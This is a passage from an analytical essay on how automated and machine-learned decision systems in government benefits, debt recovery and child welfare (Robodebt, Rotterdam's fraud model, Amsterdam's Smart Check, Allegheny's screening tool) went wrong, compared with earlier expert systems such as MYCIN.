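Caseworkers reviewed the program's results and issued the final decisions, but hundreds of thousands of those decisions were wrong. Citron attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without checking it. Her evidence suggests this was only part of the explanation, because Colorado's caseworkers often knew the program was wrong and typed in false facts to get the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. A claimant might then receive the correct benefit, but the state's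 record of that person was false.

Legislators and regulators had published the knowledge missing from CBMS, so it was not tacit. But the programmers did not know benefits policy well, and EDS did not test the rules against the law. The pilot lasted only 20 days. Testing the system on a few hundred past claims, with answers that experienced caseworkers had agreed on, would probably have exposed the errors in its rules on cancer and pregnancy, much as old cases exposed the gaps in PUFF's rules.

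Testing would not have caught every error, because benefits law has so many exceptions. Citron's example is a federal rule that limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule had six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit, and tests would reveal the omission only if they included someone covered by an exception. Most of R1's rules also dealt with special situations.

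Mistakes could remain in the rules long after they were found. The *Denver Post* reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not fix the rule until March 2007.

Other states had similar trouble. A 2007 audit of TIERS, the Texas benefits system, found that it reached the wrong answer on food stamps in four of six test cases. A class action alleged that CalWIN, a program used in California, cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had not completed a yearly review that the law did not require of them.

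A programmer can also follow the text of a law and still get it wrong. The NSW Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public agencies in New South Wales, describes a case in *The new machinery of government* (2021). A driver with too many demerit points can accept a year of good behaviour in place of a suspension. If the driver then collects more than two further points, the state must suspend the licence for twice as long. The transport agency's program sent the suspension notice automatically, but only if the licence had at least 35 days left to run. Otherwise, it sent the notice only when the driver applied for a new licence.

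One driver whose licence was about to expire assumed that the suspension had begun and did not renew. When the driver applied for a licence some months later, the program refused and issued a six-month suspension that started only then. The Act set no deadline for sending the notice, but Australian common law requires an agency in this position to act within a reasonable time. The programmers probably did not know that. A lawyer on the design team could have told them, so this is a clear failure of knowledge acquisition. It also supports Leith's argument that much of a statute's meaning lies outside its text.

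### Robodebt: an unlawful rule that worked as designed

Centrelink ran the Robodebt scheme between 2015 and November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefit. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. Centrelink could also see tax office records of what employers had paid each person over a year. When the two did not match, it asked the person to explain the difference. If the person did not reply or could not find old payslips, the program spread the yearly earnings evenly over the fortnights.

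As an invented example, suppose the full benefit is 700 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other half, and correctly receives the full benefit.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | 2,000 | 0 |
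| What the average shows | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 700 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | 0 | 700 |
| Benefit due on the average | not claimed | 300 |

Her earnings for the year are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, or an average of $1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit would have been 700 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $300 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits, and bills her $5,200 even though she owes nothing.

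Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It fails for people whose earnings vary, and many benefit claimants move in and out of work.

In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement with the victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and blamed much of the harm on removing people from the process.

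Better knowledge acquisition would not have prevented Robodebt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging were probably inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that officials went ahead anyway and that the proposal to cabinet did not mention the problem. The software met its specification, so testing it against that specification would have found nothing wrong. Test cases with answers based on the Social Security Act would have exposed the error, but someone would have had to be willing to act on the result.

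### Australia's job seekers: when "must" became "may"

Australians on unemployment benefit usually have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises people who repeatedly fail to do so. The first penalty is the loss of one week's payment, and the second is the loss of two. The third stops the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. Most of the process runs on software.

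The rule for these penalties originally read, in paraphrase:

> IF a person has persistently failed to meet the requirements,
> and has no reasonable excuse for the latest failure,
> THEN the department **must** reduce or cancel the payment.

In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether a penalty suited the person's circumstances, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. For instance, someone might have missed a morning appointment but attended later the same day. But the software did not change, and as soon as an official recorded that somebody on the third penalty had no reasonable excuse, the program cancelled the payment without an official considering whether it should.

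The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these cancellations were unlawful from April 2022 until the employment department (DEWR) paused them in July 2024. The ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reported 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. By December 2025 DEWR had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445 each. The ombudsman considered the compensation process unfair because people had to find old records to support further claims, even though the government had made the mistake.

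DEWR explained that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so nobody had planned to change the software. Its policy staff had assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment understood how the automated process worked. Together, the two groups knew enough to notice the problem, but no one was responsible for comparing each change in the law with the program. This was probably among the easiest failures in this section to prevent, because a single word would have been enough to start a review, whereas XCON's maintainers had to keep up with thousands of changed rules a year.

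Correcting it would still have taken more than editing a rule. The program needed a new step at which an official could decide not to cancel, because a rule that says "may", unlike one that says "must", can't run without a person. Officials also needed guidance on how to decide.

The 964 people were affected by only one of the framework's penalties. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the whole computer system and found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the law. Deloitte later agreed to refund part of its fee because its published report cited works that did not exist. DEWR said the findings still stood. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had reached similar conclusions in its own investigation, which makes the main finding more credible.

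DEWR has since begun to resume the penalties. In its August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, it promised to resume each one only when the department's secretary was satisfied that the software and the decision-making followed the law. On 26 October it resumed two: one that stops payments to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of missing a requirement, and one that suspends payments to people who refuse work. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027.

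The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the four-week rule in a single year before the pause. That figure covers all cancellations under the rule, whether or not they were lawful, but it shows how many people an error in applying it could affect. Less than a week before the restart, Brookes (2026) reported in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* that the "necessary IT changes" and staff training were still being put in place.

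Progress toward a more general law has been slow. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. Parliament had already ordered DEWR's secretary in 2022 to set rules for the fair treatment of job seekers who use its digital services. DEWR drafted the rules but held them back to avoid conflict with the government-wide plan, and they were still not in force in August 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued them and revised them later.

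### Nobody to consider the exception

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and debts for New South Wales, can recover an unpaid fine by issuing a garnishee order, which requires the debtor's bank to hand over money from the account. The debtor gets no specific warning of the order, though the agency will usually have sent at least three notices about the fine. Staff once issued these orders by hand. Weatherall and colleagues report that the number of orders (not debtors) rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, after the agency automated the work.

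The law left the agency to decide whether to issue an order. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) found that the process was unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019. The ombudsman's legal advisers had concluded that no authorised person had done the reasoning each decision required. Some orders caused hardship to people on low incomes or benefits, because an order can take money a person needs for rent or food. The agency then involved an official, but until March 2022 the system still did not give officials a clear and complete basis for deciding. The state's Solicitor General advised that the version in use since May 2022 was lawful.

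*Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston* rejected comparisons with Robodebt because the people concerned really did owe their fines. That distinction is fair, since Centrelink's program got the debt wrong, while Revenue NSW's program treated the choice of how to collect a genuine debt as automatic.

Better knowledge acquisition could have reduced the harm, because financial counsellors could have told the designers about the hardship before the system went live. The agency made its system fairer after people complained to the ombudsman. Since March 2019 it has applied a minimum balance that orders should not touch, set at A$587.50 by 2024. A minimum balance can't cover every case, such as a debtor who has written to explain an unusual situation. The NSW Ombudsman recommended that the system send such letters to a manual process or flag them for the official to read before issuing an order,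 and the NSW Government accepted all the recommendations. More rules would not have made the earlier process lawful, because the law required a person to decide. The 2004 Australian principles had already warned agencies against automating discretion.

Sometimes a program shuts people out before anyone looks at their case. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form made applicants choose their status from a menu that had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. State law allowed such claims, but the form was the only way to apply, and staff could not override it. Citron treats this as a decision by the software, since the missing option had the same effect as a refusal. After legal action, Florida agreed to fix the form. The form's designers could have avoided the problem by asking caseworkers what kinds of people applied for benefits, or by letting applicants choose "other" and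 explain.

Tennessee's Medicaid system, which Deloitte and other contractors built for more than $400 million, had coding errors and handled unusual cases badly. Thirty-five adults and children sued the state in 2020, and in August 2024 the federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in favour of a larger class. He found that the system often failed to load the right data, placed people in the wrong households, and made incorrect decisions. It also ended people's coverage without first checking whether they qualified in another way. Medicaid has many eligibility categories, so someone who no longer qualifies as a low-income parent may still qualify because of a disability.

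Crenshaw wrote that people entitled to Medicaid should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. The eligibility categories were written down in law, so better knowledge acquisition and testing could have put all of them into the software. But a state that makes thousands of decisions will still get some wrong, and the people affected need someone with the authority and time to correct the mistakes.

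### Coding the new Medicaid work rules

American states now have to add complicated new rules to these systems. Under a federal law of July 2025, states that extended Medicaid to more low-income adults must require many of those adults to work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. States must start by 1 January 2027, although the federal health secretary can give some of them more time.

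Part of the law resembles the income averaging at the centre of Robodebt. A person can also meet the requirement by earning at least $580 in a month, which is 80 times the hourly federal minimum wage of $7.25. For seasonal workers, the state may use average monthly income over the previous six months. Suppose a fruit picker earns $1,200 a month for three months and nothing for the next three. The average is $600, so the picker meets the requirement as a seasonal worker. Someone in an ordinary job with the same earnings would not meet it through income in the months without pay. Averaging is lawful here because the Act permits it, but only for seasonal workers. A programmer could get this wrong by averaging everyone's income or no one's.

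Other parts of the law are harder to code. It exempts people who are "medically frail", a phrase that covers some listed conditions but also "serious or complex" ones, and a computer can't decide from the text alone which illnesses count. It also exempts parents of children aged 13 or under and people who care for someone with a disability. A state may have no record of that care, so a person may be exempt even when a program finds no exemption in the data. The Nationality Act program had the same problem with abandoned babies, and its team settled it in the child's favour. States have to choose what their programs will do when information is missing.

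Arkansas gives some idea of how much that choice matters. In 2018 it introduced a work requirement for some Medicaid recipients, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage within a few months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults there and estimated in 2019 that more than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted either already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The estimate relies on what people told interviewers, but even if it is somewhat too high, the rules should have protected most of the people at risk. Many of them did not know about the requirement or had trouble reporting their hours online. A program that encoded the law perfectly would still have cut them off if it treated a missing report as proof that they had not worked.

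## What human knowledge do learned systems in government still depend on?

Someone has to state the rules for a hand-coded program. Some government decisions have no rule to state, such as which of several thousand benefit claims deserve a closer look. For these, some agencies have fitted a formula to past cases. The formula usually produces a risk score, a number used to rank people by how likely some outcome is.

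To build a risk score, an agency first chooses a target, the outcome it wants to predict. It gathers past cases, each with a label, the recorded value of the target for that case. It then chooses the inputs, the facts about each person that the formula may use, and a computer fits the formula to the cases. The agency sets a threshold above which a score counts as high, and managers decide what staff should do about high scores. Fitting replaces the work of writing rules and choosing certainty factors, but people still make the other choices, most of which a knowledge engineer would have recognised.

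### A stand-in for harm

American child-welfare agencies took up risk scores early. When the American Civil Liberties Union surveyed the states in 2021, 26 had considered using predictive tools and 11 were using them, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The best-known tool is used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Call screeners at the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the screeners can look up hundreds of data items on a family, including criminal records and past contact with child welfare, more than anyone can weigh systematically for each call. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed these data into a score from 1 to 20.

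The county wanted to know which children were in danger, but no database records that. Much abuse never comes to light, and deaths from abuse are too rare to fit a formula to. The county's own investigators decide whether a report was well founded, so their findings would have been a poor check on the county. The developers therefore chose events that appeared reliably in the records. The first version predicted whether, within two years, a child whose case the county had not investigated would be reported again, and whether a child whose case it had investigated would be removed from home. A later version predicted only removal, which has the advantage of requiring a judge's approval.

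Removal is a decision by the authorities, and it measures harm only indirectly. If caseworkers and judges remove children from poor families more readily than from others, the formula will give poor families higher scores even where the children are equally safe. The developers found in hospital records that high-scoring children came in with injuries more often, so the score tracks danger to some extent. But screeners have to decide something other than what the score predicts. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny's screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's situation than on the risk the tool predicted.

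MYCIN's builders also had to decide what their program should conclude, but they could name their target, the identity of an organism, and a laboratory could later confirm it.

Rotterdam's target was cruder. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to help decide whom to call in for a check. Its label counted any benefit that did not match a person's circumstances as a violation, so it did not distinguish a forgotten form from deliberate fraud. The city itself said that many violations occurred because recipients did not understand their duty to report small changes at once. An experienced investigator would surely have distinguished confusion from cheating, because they have different signs.

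### Labels from past investigations

Most agencies know only about the errors they have looked for. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 benefit recipients, 100 of whom have an error in their claim. The city checks twice as many randomly chosen recipients in South as in North.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recipients with an error | 100 | 100 |
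| Recipients checked | 100 | 200 |
| Errors recorded | 10 | 20 |
| Recorded errors as a share of all recipients | 1% | 2% |
| Recorded errors as a share of those checked | 10% | 10% |

If the city labels everyone it did not check as honest, people in South appear twice as risky, although the districts are identical. If it then divides the next year's 300 checks in proportion to the recorded errors, South gets 200 again, and the city again finds twice as many errors there. The new records match the formula every year, so collecting more of them does not correct it.

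The builders can avoid this by using only the people the city checked, since the error rate among them is 10 per cent in both districts. But that works only if the city chose people the same way everywhere. If it checked people in North at random and people in South only after tips from neighbours, and three in ten tips were right, it would find 60 errors among the 200 people checked in South. That is a rate of 30 per cent, so the formula would rate people in South as three times as risky as people in North.

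Rotterdam was in a similar position. Its training data came from people it had picked at random, after anonymous tips, or in campaigns against whole categories, such as all the men in one postcode. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its training data, found that about half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent in the city's random sample. Nobody outside the city knows which groups the selection made look worse, because Rotterdam did not release the labels.

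The sample also had too few young people. The city trained the 2021 model on 12,707 past investigations. A sample that matched the city's welfare recipients would have included about 880 people under 27, but this one included 52. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and young people scored highest. PUFF's engineers had picked their first 100 patients to cover the range of lung disease. An expert reading through Rotterdam's cases might have noticed how few young people there were.

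Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says that the model did not process age. Lighthouse's account is more reliable on this point because Lighthouse had the model file and the city's own evaluations.

### What the formula may look at

Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (WIRED, 2023, republished by the Pulitzer Center) counted 54 that recorded caseworkers' opinions, such as how well a person could persuade others. Caseworkers could also write a general comment, but the model received only a 1 if they had written one and a 0 if they had not. A note that somebody showed "no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that they were keen to achieve them. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would go into a risk score. About half the people in the data had the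 code 0 for their native language, and the city could not explain what 0 meant.

The model contained much expert judgement, but nobody had asked the experts how their judgements related to fraud. A knowledge engineer would have asked a caseworker when and why a comment mattered. The soybean program's builders chose their descriptors with similar care.

WIRED's reporters measured how the inputs affected the ranking by changing one person's details. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th on a list where the highest numbers marked the greatest risk. The reporters then changed him into a woman with two children who had recently left a long relationship and was struggling to pay bills. None of those facts breaks a welfare rule, but together they moved the person up almost 12,000 places, into the top tenth, from which the city chose people to investigate.

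Removing sensitive inputs doesn't solve this, because other inputs can stand in for them. Rotterdam's model had no input for ethnicity, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language. In Lighthouse's tests, people who struggled with Dutch were more than twice as likely as fluent speakers to score in the top tenth. In Allegheny, American Civil Liberties Union researchers found that use of the county's mental-health and similar services could raise a child's score by as much as three points on a 20-point scale, Youth Today reported. A family that paid a private therapist would leave no such record with the county.

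Fitting the model took little help from experts. Rotterdam's program built 500 decision trees one after another, each with up to nine questions and correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. This was a much larger version of ID3's method, which built a single tree, and it had the same tendency to pick up patterns that rest on a handful of cases.

### Drawing the line and acting on it

MYCIN's builders treated any certainty factor below 0.2 as unknown because they judged the evidence too weak. Rotterdam's threshold for re-examining people depended mainly on how many its staff could interview. The municipality agreed the yearly number of re-examinations with its council, and officials invited the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average, alongside those chosen in other ways.

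In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than choosing at random. If that refers to the share of checks that found a violation, and random checks found violations in 21 of every 100 cases, the model would have found them in about 32. That would help investigators, but about 68 of every 100 people called in would still have done nothing wrong. Some checks involved home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

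Staff then decide how to act on the score. Allegheny's guidelines strongly encourage screeners to investigate the highest-scoring cases, though a supervisor can approve an exception. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reviews research in which screeners were told so little about how the tool worked that they made a game of guessing the scores. Their judgement still helped. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners were less likely to follow the score in cases where a technical fault had caused the tool to display a wrong one. In another study of the county, the screeners' decisions produced a gap of 9 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, whereas following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20.

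*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and three co-authors, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the tool gave too much weight to the past and did not account for the family's context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. This protects families when a score is wrong, but it also loses the benefit of accurate scores.

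A disabled couple whose child was taken from them allege that an Allegheny County caseworker told them "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, carried an Associated Press report that civil rights complaints about the county's risk-scoring tool had reached the US Justice Department. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the couple's lawsuit, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals and opposes the tool. The suit names people rather than the software as defendants, so it may end without a ruling on whether a county may use such a score.

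### Smart Check: Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing its own model in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal became national news. The tax authority had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, many of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Officials chose some of the parents to check using a learned risk model, and one of its inputs was whether a parent was a Dutch national. Lighthouse considers the extent of the model's role unclear, because officials also investigated whole childminding agencies at once. Much of the damage came later, from how the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law. A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove payment of the last €100 of their own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The model affected who came under suspicion, but this all-or-nothing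 rule turned small errors into ruinous debts, and would have done so however officials had chosen the parents.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. A new model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the first reading, send fewer people to investigators, and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

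The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation worthy", which it admitted was open to interpretation. The designers cut the inputs to 15, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which might have indicated ethnicity. The model added up a separate contribution for each input, so staff could see what had raised a score. The system flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

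Some of the changes came from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, which objected to inputs such as year of birth. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, but the city went ahead. The council had argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way.

It then had to decide what a fair model was. The figures below, scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group, come from figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model.

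| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, according to officials | 597 | 470 |
| Flagged by the model | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33% | 40% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with sound applications | 44% | 26% |

The model was much harder on non-Dutch applicants by the last measure, but harder on Dutch applicants by the share of flags that were wrong. No adjustment could have made the groups equal on every measure. If the model had flagged 400 people in each group and been wrong about 150 of them, it would have wrongly flagged 150 of the 403 non-Dutch people with sound applications and 150 of the 530 Dutch ones, so an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to be flagged. As long as the groups differed in how many applications were worth investigating, only a model that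 made no wrong flags could have avoided this problem.

The city chose to equalise the number of wrong flags per 1,000 applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a political judgement that could not have come from the data or the caseworkers. On that measure, the original model was about 30 per cent worse for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

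The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do before they automate. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to send Dutch applicants and women to investigators without cause.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training cases. Suppose, for example, that investigators had found fault with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. The program could count each faulty non-Western case as 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 of a case and each sound one as 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, and do the reverse for Western applicants. Both groups would then appear to have errors half the time, so the formula would gain nothing from inputs that only hinted at nationality. Anyone who reweights cases this way assumes that the investigators, not the applications, caused the difference in the labels. That may well have been true in Amsterdam, but the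 city had no unbiased set of cases to show it.

After reweighting, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Lighthouse found the wider gap in its own tests, because the city had not checked its results for parents. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

In mid-2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also flagged more people than before, though it was meant to flag fewer. According to Lighthouse, it was hardly better than the old process at finding applications with errors.

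openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a kinder account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method with fewer wrong flags, while the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse's version rests on counts that the city itself supplied, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. By Lighthouse's account the model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no proper comparison with what they would have done. Either way, the claim that Smart Check beat the caseworkers is weak.

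The extra flags were probably easier to explain than the change in the direction of the bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of recipients. Suppose a model catches 70 per cent of faulty applications and wrongly flags 30 per cent of sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications are faulty, it flags 500 people, 350 of them correctly. If only 70 are faulty, it flags 49 of those and 279 others, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct. Lighthouse points out that a higher threshold would have reduced the flags, but this does not explain why the bias changed direction. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from the people in the training data, and with so few cases in each group, chance may also have played a part.

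Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year to refine the model. But the city could not be sure the model was not discriminating, and in November 2023 the alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, and Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on it, has said the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

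The caseworkers took over again, and the city had already measured their biases. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, found this hard to accept, with good reason. The city had promised a report on bias in the human process but postponed it several times.

### Applying a rule and forecasting a life

Amsterdam has also automated some decisions on support for the self-employed. According to the Algorithm Register, the program compares an applicant's answers with official records, much as staff would, and grants about 5 per cent of applications without an official's involvement. One condition is that the business will earn enough again within six months, and the program relies on the applicant's own declaration for this.

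A rule such as a savings limit can be wrong or out of date, and so can the records it is applied to. But on the day of the decision, the applicant's savings are either over the limit or not, and a bank statement can prove it. Smart Check and Rotterdam's model assessed whether a claim already had a fault that nobody had discovered, which an investigation could confirm or rule out. Allegheny's score concerns a future event that the county's next action may prevent.

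The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone can forecast such events. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton University, and his colleagues published the results in 2020. They used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, with nearly 13,000 items of data on each of some 4,200 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. They asked researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers gave out the answers for half the families and kept the rest for scoring. The challenge drew predictions from 160 teams, many using the latest machine-learning methods.

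The organisers scored each prediction with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction ÷ squared errors of guessing the average)

On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is guessing the average for every family, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs that a specialist had chosen: the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same or a similar outcome when the child was nine. The teams tended to fail on the same families, whatever method they used.

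This strongly supports Feigenbaum's view that a little of the right knowledge matters more than a powerful method. It also suggests that the missing information was not in the data, since no technique found it. The result has limits, because the challenge had far fewer families than a county's records do, and an agency that only wants to decide whom to visit first needs a useful ranking rather than an accurate forecast for each person.

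Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan built on such results in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight such systems, including Allegheny's, and argued that the same faults recur however careful the developers are. The recorded target differs from what the agency cares about, the people in the training data differ from those the agency serves, and life outcomes are hard to predict. Adjusting the formula can't fix unequal treatment of groups, giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings, and people change their behaviour to suit the score.

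Their strongest objection is that a good prediction may still be a poor guide to action. A score might correctly show that a family will probably lose its child within two years, but not whether rent money, drug treatment or an investigation would prevent that. Experts' rules usually included some advice about what to do. MYCIN recommended a drug, and Digital's program recommended a cabinet layout.

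Supporters of scores answer that, without them, a tired official would have to judge from the same records. Psychologists have compared formulas with human judgement since Paul Meehl's 1954 book. When William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies. The strongest recent evidence comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in an American county's child-protection service. For randomly chosen reports, workers saw a score and the chance of removal within two years at each score level. Children in those cases had roughly 30 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

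That result is hard to reconcile with rejecting all scores. The experiment measured something everyone wants to prevent, rather than how well the tool predicted its own target, and it left the decision to the workers. But it covered only one county, and the workers used the score to help plan a response to a report they had already received. It does not support Rotterdam's use of a score to generate suspicion of people whom nobody had reported.

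Evidence of this quality is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few researchers have independently evaluated systems that agencies run. Some of the best-known research used models that no agency had deployed.

### Retraining and rewriting

Knowledge goes out of date in a learned system as it did in XCON. Rotterdam fitted a new model to the latest investigations every year. A computer can do that without an expert spending hours on each rule, which is the main attraction of learning over knowledge engineering. But about 70 per cent of the inputs in the 2017–18 model were still in the 2020–21 model. The city revised the selection of inputs four times in all, and this needed people because a model can't detect that a fact nobody recorded has become important.

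New labels also depend partly on the old model. Each year's investigations included the people whom the previous model had ranked highest, so its mistakes affected what the next one could learn. Rotterdam limited this by continuing to check some people at random. Without that sample, nobody would have known that the true rate of violations was nearer 21 per cent than 50. Random checks are expensive, and they fall on people whom the city has no reason to suspect. They serve roughly the same purpose as PUFF's 144 fresh test cases, which supplied answers that did not depend on the program.

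A pathologist using ripple-down rules could correct a comment in a minute or two, but a county that predicts removal within two years has to wait two years to find out how its newest cases turned out. In the meantime, it trains on families from an earlier period.

Hand-coded and learned systems differ most clearly when the law changes. Suppose a government doubles the savings limit for a benefit. In a hand-coded system, somebody has to notice the change and edit one number, and every later decision follows the new rule. Australia's job-seeker software shows that agencies can fail to do even this. A learned system has no such number. Its past cases include thousands of people whom investigators marked as violators for savings that are now legal, and retraining on those cases would keep raising the scores of similar people. Somebody who knows both the old law and the new one would have to relabel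 the cases, or discard them and wait for better ones.

Yearly retraining also did not remove the problem that ended Rotterdam's project. The city stopped using the model at the beginning of 2022 and tried to develop a replacement. It wanted to exclude any information that hinted at nationality or origin, such as language skills, but found that it could not. By the summer of 2023 the city had paused the work, and it later gave up, concluding that nobody could currently build an algorithm that fitted its policy.

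## Can a person find out why the system decided as it did?

Amsterdam designed Smart Check so that staff could see which facts had raised an applicant's score. MYCIN's builders had a similar aim in the 1970s, because they doubted that doctors would follow advice they could not question. The WHY and HOW commands let doctors question the advice, and TEIRESIAS also used them to help doctors find faulty rules.

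Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes part of a consultation about a patient with meningitis. In question 23, the system asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", a person whose defences against infection are weak. The doctor typed WHY three times before answering, and each reply went one step further back in the system's reasoning.

| Request | What the program wanted to establish | The rule it was trying, in paraphrase |
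|---|---|---|
| First WHY | Whether Smith was immunosuppressed | IF the patient is not a compromised host, THEN the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| Second WHY | Whether Smith had received corticosteroids | IF the patient is not immunosuppressed, THEN the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| Third WHY | Which organisms were causing the infection | IF the patient has bacterial meningitis, with only circumstantial evidence of the organism, and is receiving corticosteroids, THEN there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* |

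The doctor then answered no, and the program concluded that Smith had not received steroids, so the last rule did not apply. After the consultation, the doctor could also ask why the program had not used a rule. When the doctor asked whether it had considered steroids, the program displayed the condition that had failed, then the rule and the question that had established this.

The program's answers to WHY were accurate and easy to produce. To answer, it searched for the rule that contained the fact in question and the goal that rule served.

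### The reasons that the rules left out

Clancey discovered how little MYCIN's answers explained when he turned it into GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. He had expected rules that came from experts to make good teaching material, but a student who asked why steroids pointed to *E. coli* could only get the rule again. MYCIN did not contain the medical reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

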